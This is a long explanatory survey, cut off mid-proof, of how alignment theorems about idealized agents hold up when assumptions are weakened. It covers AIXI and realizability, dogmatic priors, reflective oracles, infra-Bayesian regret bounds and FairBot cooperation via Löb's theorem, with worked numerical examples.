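# Case histories of alignment theorems re-proved under weaker assumptions

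## What it means to drop an assumption from an alignment theorem

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals that the people who build and use them intend. Much of the field runs experiments on existing systems, while a smaller part proves theorems about agents. An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Researchers describe one mathematically and derive how it must behave, such as whether it will let people switch it off. Many of the best-known theorems were first proved for agents that nobody could build. Some had unlimited computing power, some always took the best possible action, and some knew every logical consequence of their beliefs. Each of these assumptions is an *idealization*, meaning that theorists know it is false of real systems but make it so that they can prove something.

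A theorem has the form "if the assumptions hold, the conclusion holds", so it stays true when an assumption is false of the world, but it no longer applies. Suppose someone proves that every agent that plans perfectly will resist shutdown. A chatbot does not plan perfectly, so nothing follows about whether it will resist. Some people apply the conclusion to real systems anyway, and others make the equally bad inference that the conclusion is false because the assumption is. Finding out whether the conclusion still holds requires a *re-derivation*, which is a new proof or disproof of the result with the assumption weakened or dropped.

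### Idealizations that simplify and idealizations that carry the conclusion

Philosophers of science were arguing about idealization well before alignment researchers were. Ernan McMullin, in *Galilean Idealization* (1985), took Galileo's practice as his model: the scientist simplifies a complicated thing on purpose, so as to understand it at least in part, and puts the complications back later. An example that Bakshi (2022), in *Close Idealizations of the Galilean Kind*, borrows from the philosopher John Norton makes the "putting back" concrete. Drop a body of unit mass from rest through a medium with a friction coefficient $\mu$. With $g$ for the acceleration due to gravity, its speed after time $t$ is

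$$v(t) = \frac{g}{\mu}\left(1 - e^{-\mu t}\right).$$

In a vacuum, $\mu$ is zero and the formula reduces to $v(t) = gt$. If $g$ is 9.8 metres per second squared and $\mu$ is 0.1 per second, the vacuum formula gives 9.8 metres per second after one second, but the true speed is 9.3. After a minute it gives 588, but the true speed is about 98.

The vacuum formula for a falling body implies that its speed at first grows roughly in proportion to time, and this remains true in air. The formula also implies that the speed grows without limit, but with any friction, however slight, the speed never passes $g/\mu$. The vacuum assumption only simplifies the algebra for the first conclusion, while the second depends on it. Whether an idealization is harmless therefore depends on the conclusion it is used to support.

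According to a test from the philosopher John Earman, which Luo and Chua (2026) take up in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, an effect that disappears along with the idealizations was never genuine. This test is hard to apply to theorems, because even if a reader marks every line of a proof that uses an assumption, a different proof might reach the same conclusion without it. Testing assumptions one at a time can also mislead. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, by Collin Rice, describes the usual defence of an idealization, that it distorts only details irrelevant to the result, before arguing for a different defence. People who rely on the usual defence typically check the distortions one by one. But if a conclusion follows from either of two assumptions, each will look dispensable, and dropping both may still destroy the result.

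Weisberg (2007), in *Three Kinds of Idealization*, distinguishes Galilean idealization, which ultimately aims at a complete representation, from minimalist idealization, in which the modeller keeps the few factors that matter most and never plans to restore the rest. An alignment theorist could defend the assumption of perfect planning on either ground. It might be a temporary convenience, or it might isolate competence as the one factor that makes an agent dangerous. The first defence commits the theorist to proving the result later without the assumption. The second requires showing that the mistakes real planners make don't matter to the result, and it is hard to see how to do that without adding those mistakes to the model and checking.

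*Deidealization* (Knuuttila and Morgan, 2019) also questions whether "putting back" describes what scientists do. The phrase implies that a modeller starts from the full situation, strips it down, and can therefore reverse the steps, but modellers often start with something simple and build up. Alignment theory certainly developed this way, since nobody had a full description of a realistic agent to simplify. Luo and Chua accept the objection but reply that justification never required a full reversal. For example, Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom treated the electron with Newtonian mechanics. Arnold Sommerfeld extended it to relativistic motion in 1916, recovered Bohr's version as the limit for slow electrons, and predicted the fine structure of the hydrogen spectrum, although the proton in his version still had no internal structure. By this standard, a re-derivation that removes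 one idealization and keeps four is progress, so long as its author lists the remaining assumptions, including any that the new proof introduced.

### The bet on unlimited computing power

Alignment theorists deliberately studied idealized problems first. The best-known statement of this strategy is *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), the research agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. Soares and Fallenstein argued that to trust a very capable system, one must understand both what problem it is meant to solve and why that particular system should be expected to solve it. The second kind of understanding has to wait until the system exists, but work on the first can start at once, in idealized form.

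They took chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because each step in a calculation necessarily follows from the one before, and chess moves don't. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching the whole tree of legal moves, though no computer can run it. The tree and the search through it still became the basic tools of practical chess programs, including Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997.

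Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute (MIRI), calls the method *unbounded analysis*, which means working out how a program would behave if it had more computing power than physics allows. He argues that someone who cannot solve a problem with infinite computing power certainly cannot solve it with less. In a July 2015 post for MIRI, Soares turned this into a way of choosing problems. He imagined having a computer the size of Jupiter and the goal of making as much diamond as possible. Nobody knew what program to write for it, so he inferred that some concept was missing, not just hardware.

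This argument rests on two claims. The first, that a problem we can't solve with unlimited computing power is also one we can't solve with limited computing power, is close to a truism, because any program that works on a small computer also works on a big one. The second is less certain, because it is a bet that the concepts in the unbounded solution will still be the right ones once the limits return, as they were in chess.

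Yudkowsky himself warned that the bet can fail because a theorist may simplify away the very thing that was confusing. His example is an agent deciding whether to build a successor as capable as itself. If the theorist lets the agent simulate the successor exactly, the decision is easy, but the agent then has to be larger than its successor, so the theorist has not answered the original question. One warning sign, he writes, is that the paper was too easy to write. His remedy is to name what the simplification left out and require the next solution to include it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) makes a related point about AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent that considers every computable environment. AIXI is outside its world and larger than it, whereas a real agent is a small part of its world and cannot hold a full model of it. Removing AIXI's unlimited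 computing power therefore changes the kind of reasoning required as well as the amount.

A sceptic can agree that nobody has a satisfying theory of reasoning and still doubt that looking for one will help. Momentum has a short exact formula, but computing an organism's biological fitness would require more or less the whole organism and its surroundings. The sceptic suspects that intelligence is like fitness, and that looking for its formula therefore misunderstands the subject. He has found no case in which a complete axiomatic description such as AIXI helped anyone predict or repair a fault in a working AI system. He also expects trouble when realistic limits are restored to an ideal reasoner, since the resulting approximation may lack the properties that made the ideal worth studying. Defenders concede part of this. In *Agent foundations* (2025), Alex Altair argues that mathematics is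 the right way to study agency because agency does not depend on what an agent is made of, but he adds that researchers are still working out which mathematical objects to use. Re-deriving a theorem under weaker assumptions bears on the dispute because it is an attempt to restore those limits, which is the step the sceptic distrusts.

### What can happen to a theorem

An invented example introduces the mathematics that most of these theorems share. Every morning a robot leaves a depot to deliver a parcel through one of two doors. The same door is jammed every day, and the robot has no information about which one it is. A delivery is worth 1 and a failure 0. Whatever happens, the robot is back at the depot the next morning.

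This is a *Markov decision process* (MDP), a model of an agent moving between states in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Here there is one state, the depot, and there are two actions. A *policy* is a rule that says what the agent does in each situation, which in this case includes what it has already observed. The robot is an *expected utility maximizer*: it gives each outcome $o$ a number $U(o)$ and picks the action $a$ with the highest probability-weighted average, $\sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$. Its probabilities start from a *prior*, here one half for each door being the jammed one. After each observation $e$ it revises the probability of a hypothesis $h$ by Bayes' rule,

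$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(e)}.$$

*Regret* is how much worse an agent does than the best available policy. The best policy here is to go to the working door every day.

The theorem is that the robot's total regret is at most 1, however many days it runs. The one-line proof is that a single failure reveals the jammed door, Bayes' rule moves all the probability onto that hypothesis, and the robot never tries the door again. We now drop one assumption at a time and keep the rest.

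**The conclusion carries over.** The proof assumed an even prior only for convenience. It works word for word with a prior of 99 to 1, or any other prior that gives both hypotheses a nonzero probability.

**The theorem carries over in a weaker form.** Suppose the robot learns the outcome only through a sensor that is wrong at random one day in ten. A report of failure at the left door now raises the probability of a jam there from 0.5 to only 0.9, and a few false reports can send the robot back to the bad door. Its expected regret over an unlimited run rises from 0.5 to about 0.78. That is still a small constant, but the guarantee now covers only the average, and on an unlucky run the robot can fail any number of times.

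**The theorem is reversed.** Suppose the robot gets stuck permanently the first time it tries the jammed door. The MDP gains a second state, which the robot can't leave. A wrong guess on the first morning now means that the robot makes no deliveries, so the expected regret over $T$ days is $T/2$, and no policy does better. Instead of proving that regret stays below a fixed bound, we can now prove that it must grow with time.

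**A different criterion replaces the original guarantee.** If a rival chooses each night which door to jam, after reading the robot's program but without being able to foresee its coin tosses, neither of the robot's hypotheses is true any more. By always jamming the door that the program is likelier to choose, the rival can hold any program to success on at most half the days on average, so no design can guarantee at most one failure. A theorist has to ask for something else, such as doing nearly as well as the better of the two doors would have done if used every day. A robot can achieve this by choosing at random, with a probability for each door that falls exponentially with the number of days on which that door jammed. If the rate of this fall is chosen to suit $T$, the robot's expected shortfall is at most $\sqrt{T \ln 2 / 2}$, or about 19 deliveries in 1,000 days. The theorem is valid,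 but a robot can meet its bound and still fail every other day.

Whether dropping an assumption has only weakened the bound or has changed the criterion is a matter of judgement, since replacing a hard ceiling with an average already changes the guarantee slightly. The result also depends on what replaces the assumption. With a sensor that is wrong one day in ten, the robot loses a fraction of a delivery. A sensor that is wrong half the time carries no information, and regret again grows as $T/2$. The claim that the theorem holds without perfect sensors is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the error rate.

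### The cases

Each case below starts from a published result with an identifiable idealization, which a later proof weakened or removed. The cases are ordered roughly by the year in which the idealization was first relaxed. The earliest concern reasoning: learning when the true environment is outside the agent's hypotheses, cooperation between programs that can search only for proofs of limited length, and probabilities for reasoners who do not know every logical consequence of their beliefs. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, lists as an open problem how long the proofs in the cooperation case have to be. The next cases are the off-switch game, in which a machine decides whether to let a human shut it down, and debate between AI systems as a way for a weaker judge to reach the truth. These are followed by theorems on power-seeking that no longer assume optimal agents. The money-pump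 and coherence arguments, which are meant to show that a rational agent must maximize expected utility, are then re-examined without assuming complete preferences or a fixed set of outcomes. The most recent cases are theorems about shutdown and theorems that a capable agent must contain a model of its world.

This selection of cases leaves out theorems whose idealizations nobody has tried to remove, as well as those where somebody tried, failed and published nothing. The cases can show how researchers drop an assumption and what tends to replace it, but the proportion of successes among them does not estimate the odds of success for the next theorem.

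## Learning when the true environment is outside the agent's hypotheses

The delivery robot could learn which door was jammed because one of its two hypotheses was true. This condition, called *realizability*, requires the true environment to be among the hypotheses to which the agent gives positive probability. One way to meet it is to include as many hypotheses as possible, as Hutter did when he defined AIXI in 2000.

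AIXI interacts with its environment in rounds. In round $t$ it chooses an action $a_t$ and receives a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its hypotheses are, roughly, all the environments that a computer program could simulate. An environment $\nu$ has prior weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for it, and AIXI predicts with the weighted sum

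$$\xi(e_{1:t} \mid a_{1:t}) = \sum_\nu 2^{-K(\nu)}\, \nu(e_{1:t} \mid a_{1:t}).$$

It then takes the action with the highest expected reward under $\xi$, discounting later rewards so that the total stays finite.

If the true environment $\mu$ is on the list, one term of this sum is $2^{-K(\mu)}\mu$, so $\xi$ is always at least that large. For example, if the shortest program for $\mu$ has 100 bits, the probability AIXI gives to what it has seen is at least $2^{-100}$ times the probability under $\mu$. This factor stays the same however many rounds pass, so AIXI's predictions can't stay wrong forever. Hutter proved that AIXI's estimate of the reward its own policy will earn converges to the true value. But if $\mu$ is missing from the list, its weight is zero, the inequality reduces to $\xi \geq 0$, and the proof fails.

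### When the environment contains an equal

AIXI's list of possible environments includes only those that a program can simulate, which rules out any environment containing a second AIXI. To choose an action, AIXI has to average over infinitely many programs, some of which never finish, and no program can do that. An AIXI that shares its environment with another therefore gives that environment zero probability. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) observe in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that a Bayesian agent usually needs to be more powerful than its environment. Adding AIXI to the list doesn't help, because an agent that reasons over the longer list is more powerful still and isn't on it.

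Game theorists had already faced this problem. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game forever, each making the best reply to its beliefs about the others. They proved that if every player gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use, play approaches an approximate *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player could gain more than a small amount $\varepsilon$ by changing strategy alone. The condition on beliefs, which they called a *grain of truth*, is realizability applied to opponents. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best replies to beliefs about that set.

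Leike and colleagues use the repeated prisoner's dilemma to show how easily the grain-of-truth condition fails. In each round, both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains by defecting whatever the other does. Suppose each player thinks the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until somebody defects, and then defect forever. The best reply to any such belief is a strategy of the same kind, so the condition holds. Now suppose the players also consider tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's last move. The best reply is no longer in the set they consider, and Kalai and Lehrer's theorem doesn't apply. John Nachbar, and later Dean Foster and Peyton Young, proved impossibility theorems suggesting that no rich set of strategies would satisfy the condition.

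### Realizability without optimality

AIXI may behave badly even when the true environment is among its hypotheses. Its prior depends on program lengths, which depend on the programming language (strictly, on the choice of universal Turing machine). This hardly matters for pure prediction, because changing the language changes the number of errors only by a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that this guarantee does not extend to agents that act.

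"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs a *dogmatic prior* for any computable policy $\pi$, however foolish. The prior puts weight $1/2$ on an environment that behaves exactly like the mixture $\xi$ while the agent follows $\pi$, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. It puts weight $\varepsilon/2$ on $\xi$ itself. Every computable environment still has positive weight, so realizability holds. But as long as the agent follows $\pi$, the two components make identical predictions, so no observation can shift the odds between them. The probability assigned to the punishing environment stays at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$.

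With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ that probability is about 0.91, so the agent expects an average reward of at most 0.09 if it deviates. It will follow $\pi$ as long as it expects an average reward above 0.1 from $\pi$. If the task is to predict bits and $\pi$ gets one in three right, the agent keeps following $\pi$ even though guessing at random would get about half right.

Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in one. Leike and Hutter showed that every policy is Pareto optimal, because wherever a rival departs from a given policy, some computable environment gives the policy a reward of 1 forever and the rival 0. AIXI also gets the top score on Shane Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which is expected reward under the universal prior. But under a suitably chosen prior, doing nothing scores within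 $\varepsilon$ of the maximum. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence that depends on the language used to define the prior.

Requiring short translations to and from a standard language does not exclude all the bad languages. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the dogmatic language can run standard programs with only 7 extra bits, and the reverse translation is short whenever $\pi$ is simple. Somebody also has to choose the standard. Limiting the agent's computing power doesn't remove the problem either. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's doctoral thesis, describes a prior that stops AIXItl, a version of AIXI with bounded running time and program length, from taking any action.

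AIXI still learns to predict the results of what it does, but it may never learn about what it doesn't try. An agent in an unknown environment therefore needs a reason to explore as well as a hypothesis class that contains the true environment. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp adds exploration, and its value, averaged over time, approaches the best achievable in every computable environment, whatever programming language is used to define its prior. However, it sometimes explores even when it judges the result very likely to be disastrous. It can also satisfy the optimality criterion by falling into a trap, since the best policy available there may be very poor.

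### Oracles that answer questions about themselves

In 2015 Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced *reflective oracles*, which let agents of equal power include one another in their hypotheses. In computability theory, an *oracle* is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can. An agent reasoning about programs that use an ordinary oracle needs a stronger oracle, so it still can't include equally powerful agents in its hypotheses. A reflective oracle answers questions about machines that may consult the same oracle.

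A query consists of a machine $T$ that can toss coins, an input $x$ and a fraction $p$, and it asks whether $T$ outputs 1 on $x$ with probability above $p$. Write $\lambda$ for that probability and $O$ for the probability that the oracle answers yes. If $T$ always finishes, the oracle must satisfy

$$O(T,x,p) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \lambda > p,\\ 0 & \text{if } \lambda < p,\\ \text{any value from 0 to 1} & \text{if } \lambda = p.\end{cases}$$

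If $T$ sometimes runs for ever, the oracle may divide the missing probability between the outputs 0 and 1.

A reflective oracle avoids contradiction because it may give either answer, or answer at random, when the probability it is asked about exactly equals the threshold. Consider a machine that asks the oracle whether the machine itself will output 1 with probability above one half, and then does the opposite, outputting 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. Let $q$ be the probability of a yes, so that the machine outputs 1 with probability $1-q$. If $q$ is above one half, $1-q$ is below one half, so the oracle must always say no and $q$ must be 0. If $q$ is below one half, the oracle must always say yes and $q$ must be 1. Both cases are contradictory, so every reflective oracle must say yes with probability exactly one half. This is allowed because the machine then outputs 1 with probability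 one half, which equals the threshold. If the machine asks about 0.7 instead of one half, the same reasoning shows that the oracle must say yes with probability 0.3.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that some oracle meets the condition for every query at once. Their proof uses a fixed-point argument and gives no method for finding such an oracle.

Leike and colleagues used the oracle to solve the grain of truth problem for a very large class: all the environments that a coin-tossing machine with access to a given reflective oracle can compute. They showed that a Bayesian mixture over this class belongs to the class. They then had to show the same for the best reply to the mixture, where the difficulty is that no program can always tell whether two real numbers are exactly equal, and so cannot always compare the values of two actions. Their solution is to build a machine that outputs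 1 with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(V(\alpha) - V(\beta) + 1\right),$$

where $V$ is the expected value of an action, and to ask the oracle whether this exceeds one half. If $\alpha$ is worth 0.8 and $\beta$ 0.6, the machine outputs 1 with probability 0.6, the oracle says yes, and the agent picks $\alpha$. If the values are equal, the oracle may randomize, which does no harm because either action is optimal. An agent can therefore assign positive probability to an environment that contains agents just like itself.

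Dogmatic priors can still ruin the outcome if the players don't know what game they are in. In matching pennies, the first player wins a round if the two coins show the same side, and the second wins if they differ. Leike and colleagues describe priors under which the first player repeats the cycle heads, heads, tails while the second always shows heads. The first player wins two rounds in three and never tries showing heads every time, which would win every round.

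For unknown games, they replaced the Bayes-optimal agent with one that uses *Thompson sampling*. This agent draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. The randomness produces enough exploration. In any computable environment with several such agents, the probability that an agent's policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best reply converges to 1. This restores convergence to equilibrium, but for a different kind of agent than in the original theorem.

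*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) returns to Kalai and Lehrer's original agents. Leike and Taylor were among the co-authors, and they acknowledge that the 2016 paper had not correctly stated or proved a solution to that version of the problem. The 2024 paper solves it by proving that in a known repeated game with computable payoffs, Bayesian players with a suitable prior over the oracle-computable strategies end up playing much as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care mainly about the next round come close to tossing fair coins, although a Bayesian always has a deterministic best reply. The paper also extends the construction to games with more than two actions and proves convergence for Thompson sampling in arbitrary computable games that the players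 don't know.

This result has to be reconciled with the impossibility theorems. Nachbar's theorem assumes, roughly, that for every random strategy in the set, the set also contains a deterministic strategy whose moves the random one makes with at least some fixed probability. The oracle-computable strategies violate this assumption. Foster and Young's argument adds a random real number to each payoff. The players are then almost never exactly indifferent, so they stop randomizing, and either they fail to predict each other or they pass up an easy win. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable, so it cannot accommodate arbitrary real perturbations, and that the oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to make two values exactly equal, as their theorem requires.

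### What "limit-computable" buys

A quantity is *limit-computable* if some program prints a series of guesses that converges to it, even if nobody can tell how close the current guess is. For example, whether a given program ever halts is limit-computable, because we can guess "no", run the program, and change the guess to "yes" if it halts. The guess is eventually right, but while it is "no", an observer can't tell whether it is final.

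Leike and colleagues proved that some reflective oracle is limit-computable. Their algorithm lists all possible queries. At stage $k$ it assigns each of the first $k$ queries an answer probability that is a multiple of $2^{-k}$, runs the machines in those queries for $k$ steps, and checks the answers for consistency. If the answers are inconsistent, it goes back and tries others. Since each stage has finitely many options, every earlier choice eventually stops changing.

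Ordinary programs can therefore approximate the agents in the convergence theorems, getting arbitrarily close given enough time. However, the error after any finite run is unknown, so the theorems don't guarantee the performance of any program that has to act by a deadline. A computable reflective oracle would improve on this, but none can exist. If one did, the machine in the liar example could calculate the oracle's answer probability and reliably do the opposite.

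All the players must also use the same reflective oracle, although many different ones exist. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify, though they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture. The repair therefore no longer requires an agent to be more powerful than its environment, but it does require separate agents to resolve their paradoxes in the same way.

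### Agents that predict themselves

AIXI predicts its percepts but not its own actions. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) predict both, because their hypotheses describe whole "universes" that include the agent. The paper uses reflective oracles to construct a class that contains every computable universe and still has a grain of truth.

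The agents converge to a different kind of equilibrium from Nash. Under the universal prior, a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, so it gets more weight. An agent's own choice then becomes evidence about what similar agents will do. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, a Nash player defects, but one of these agents can cooperate because it expects its copy to do the same. Whether cooperating is rational is disputed. It is rational under evidential decision theory, which favors the action that would be the best news about the world, but not under causal decision theory, which counts only what the action causes. The general convergence result of Meulemans and colleagues also guarantees less than a Nash equilibrium in one respect, since each agent's policy need only be nearly the best reply to its own beliefs, which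 may be wrong about things that never happen.

A 2026 result used the same machinery to study data that no hypothesis fully describes. *Solomonoff induction*, the predictive half of AIXI, forecasts the next bit of a sequence by weighting hypotheses by program length. Suppose every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule. Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane had shown that the standard Solomonoff predictor can fail to learn even this repetition, although a normalized version succeeds. Their counterexample sets the odd-numbered bits based on the predictor's own forecasts.

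*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) showed that the reflective version does learn such partial rules. The proof constructs a hypothesis that follows the rule wherever it applies and copies the predictor's forecasts everywhere else. The standard predictor's forecasts are harder to compute than its hypotheses are allowed to be, so that hypothesis may not be in its class. With a reflective oracle, the hypothesis is always in the class, and the predictor can't do much worse than any hypothesis in its class.

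The theorem covers any computable rule that confines the probability of the next bit to an interval. Let $d_t$ be the distance between the forecast at step $t$ and the interval, and let $K$ be the length of the rule in bits. For any process that obeys the rule,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} d_t^2\right] \leq \frac{(K + C)\ln 2}{2},$$

where $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the rule. If $K + C$ is 100, the right-hand side is about 35, so the expected number of forecasts that miss the interval by more than 0.1 is at most about 3,500 in an infinite sequence. The rest of the process may be uncomputable or even hostile. Realizability has shrunk to the requirement that some simple partial description is true, though Kusum proves this only for prediction. An agent that acts on a partial description also needs a way to deal with what the description leaves open.

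### Planning for the worst case

*Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to develop in 2020, deals with it by assuming the worst. A hypothesis is a convex set $\Psi$ of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the value of a reward function $f$ is its lowest expectation over the set:

$$\mathbb{E}_\Psi[f] = \min_{\mu \in \Psi} \mathbb{E}_\mu[f].$$

The agent picks the policy that maximizes this minimum. Economists call uncertainty *Knightian* when one can't attach probabilities to it. An infra-Bayesian agent can still use ordinary probabilities where it has grounds for them.

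An agent with such beliefs can abandon its own plan if it updates by considering only the branch it observes. Suppose one forecast puts the chance of rain at 0.9, another puts it at 0.1, and the agent has no basis for weighing them. If the weather stays dry, the agent receives 1. If it rains, the agent must choose $x$ or $y$. Action $x$ is worth 0.2 if the first forecast is right and 0.9 if the second is, while $y$ is worth 0.5 and 0.1. Before the weather is known, planning on $x$ guarantees an expected value of $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.28$ and planning on $y$ guarantees $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.55$, so the agent plans on $y$. If it then rains and the agent considers only the rainy branch, $x$ guarantees 0.2 and $y$ only 0.1, so it switches to $x$. The infra-Bayesian update prevents this by keeping each forecast's probability of rain and its value for the dry branch. The agent therefore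 makes the same comparison after the rain as before, and keeps to $y$.

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, prove learning guarantees for agents with such beliefs. They argue against ordinary realizability on the grounds that any family of distributions containing an exact description of the physical world would be intractably large. Partial descriptions are easier to obtain. For example, a household robot might have good probabilities for how objects move but only a range of possibilities for how people will behave.

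In their framework a model $M$ assigns each action a set of possible outcome distributions. $M$ is true if the environment always picks from the set, even if it picks maliciously and in response to everything the agent has done. Let $f^M(a)$ be the worst expected reward of action $a$ under $M$. The regret over $T$ rounds is

$$\max_{\theta \text{ consistent with } M}\left(T \max_a f^M(a) - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^T r_t\right]\right),$$

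where $\theta$ is the environment and $r_t$ the reward in round $t$. The agent is compared with what it could have guaranteed had it known $M$ from the start. Comparing it with the best policy in hindsight would be more demanding, but for some problems of this type that regret grows exponentially with the length of an episode, so the authors chose a criterion that an algorithm can meet.

One of their bounds concerns Markov decision processes in which the environment may choose each transition from a set. With $S$ states, $A$ actions, episodes of $H$ steps and a condition that keeps the guaranteed reward per episode at 1 or below, some algorithm has regret of order

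$$\sqrt{H^2 S^3 A T}$$

over $T$ episodes, up to logarithmic factors. Take 5 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, and ignore the constant and the logarithms. The bound is then $\sqrt{50{,}000\,T}$, which says nothing for the first 50,000 episodes. After 5 million, the average shortfall is at most 0.1 per episode. The algorithm is not computationally efficient, and whether a polynomial-time one can match its dependence on $T$ is open. It learns through a kind of prediction market among hypotheses, an idea related to logical induction, which belongs to a later case.

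This weakens the realizability assumption but doesn't remove it, since at least one model in the class must still be true. A model that permits anything would meet this requirement, but it guarantees nothing. If several models are true, the agent's average reward eventually comes close to or exceeds the best of their guarantees. The agent therefore still learns to exploit a favorable environment if some model in its class describes what makes it favorable.

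### The first experiments

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working infra-Bayesian agent, for problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. When given a single distribution instead of a set, the agent matched an ordinary Bayesian agent exactly.

In one experiment, the agent repeatedly chose between two levers. The first paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown mechanism could reset both probabilities before every pull. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second lever, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. The Bayesian agents were each certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, and some of them chose the first lever and risked an average of 0.3. This comparison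 favors the infra-Bayesian agent because, according to the paper, a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have pulled the second lever.

They also tested Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts \$10 in an opaque box only if it expects the agent not to take a second box containing \$1. The agent took only the opaque box when the predictor was more than 55% accurate and took both boxes when it was less accurate, which is optimal. But the agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn.

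In the most informative test, one lever paid 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent didn't know which was which. In "risky" worlds, the better-paying lever was also a trap, with a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The Bayesian agents had a prior probability that the world was risky, whereas the infra-Bayesian agent treated this as Knightian uncertainty and assigned it no single probability.

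| Worlds that were risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Thompson sampling hardly helped the Bayesian agent with the wrong prior, whose median regret was still 595.2. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to a regret of 39.6. Each pull of the worse lever adds 0.4 to regret on average, so this is equivalent to 99 such pulls, compared with one for the Bayesian agent.

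The Bayesian in this experiment gives risky worlds a probability of 1%, so the truth is among its hypotheses and the experiment doesn't test a failure of realizability. The agent fails because catastrophes are too rare to correct a bad prior in time, which is closer to Leike and Hutter's problem than to Kalai and Lehrer's. Assistance games provide another case in which the truth is missing altogether, because the machine's model of the human is wrong. Aryal and colleagues also report that their agent's regret bounds still grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so nobody has yet shown a working agent that achieves the square-root growth Appel and Kosoy proved possible.

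## Provable cooperation between programs with limited proof search

Reflective oracles let equally powerful agents predict each other, but no computer can implement one. A program can instead predict another by reading its source code and proving a theorem about what it will do. This can change the outcome of a prisoner's dilemma even when the programs play only once. Suppose each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets −1. When the players can't read each other's source code, the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect.

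In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied what happens when each program can read the other's code before moving. He defined a *program equilibrium* as a pair of programs such that neither designer would gain by submitting a different program. Two copies of CliqueBot are an example. CliqueBot cooperates if the opponent's source code is identical to its own and otherwise defects, so a designer who replaced one copy would get at most 0 instead of 2. CliqueBot is also *unexploitable*, meaning it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. However, it defects against a copy of itself that is formatted differently or translated into another programming language.

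### How Löb's theorem ends the regress

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) looked for programs that respond to what the opponent does and ignore how its code is written. Their FairBot cooperates if and only if Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, proves that the opponent will cooperate with it. PA can express statements about programs and proofs because both can be encoded as numbers. FairBot cannot be exploited as long as everything PA proves is true.

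When FairBot plays a copy of itself, there seems to be an endless regress. The first copy needs a proof that the second will cooperate, which depends on whether the second finds a proof that the first will cooperate, and so on. Barasz and colleagues nevertheless showed that both copies cooperate, a result they credit to Vladimir Slepnev. The proof uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write $\Box\varphi$ for the statement "PA has a proof of $\varphi$", and $\text{PA} \vdash \varphi$ for the fact that it does have one. Löb's theorem is that

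$$\text{if } \text{PA} \vdash (\Box\varphi \to \varphi), \text{ then } \text{PA} \vdash \varphi.$$

The condition is stronger than it looks. We expect anything PA proves to be true, but PA can prove "if PA proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$" only when it can prove $\varphi$ itself.

Let $C$ be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If PA has a proof of $C$, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, and will therefore cooperate. This follows from the source code, so PA proves $\Box C \to C$, and by Löb's theorem it proves $C$.

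The proof of Löb's theorem for this case shows why the regress disappears. It uses Gödel's method of constructing statements that refer to themselves. Let $\Psi$ be the statement "If PA proves this statement, then both FairBots cooperate."

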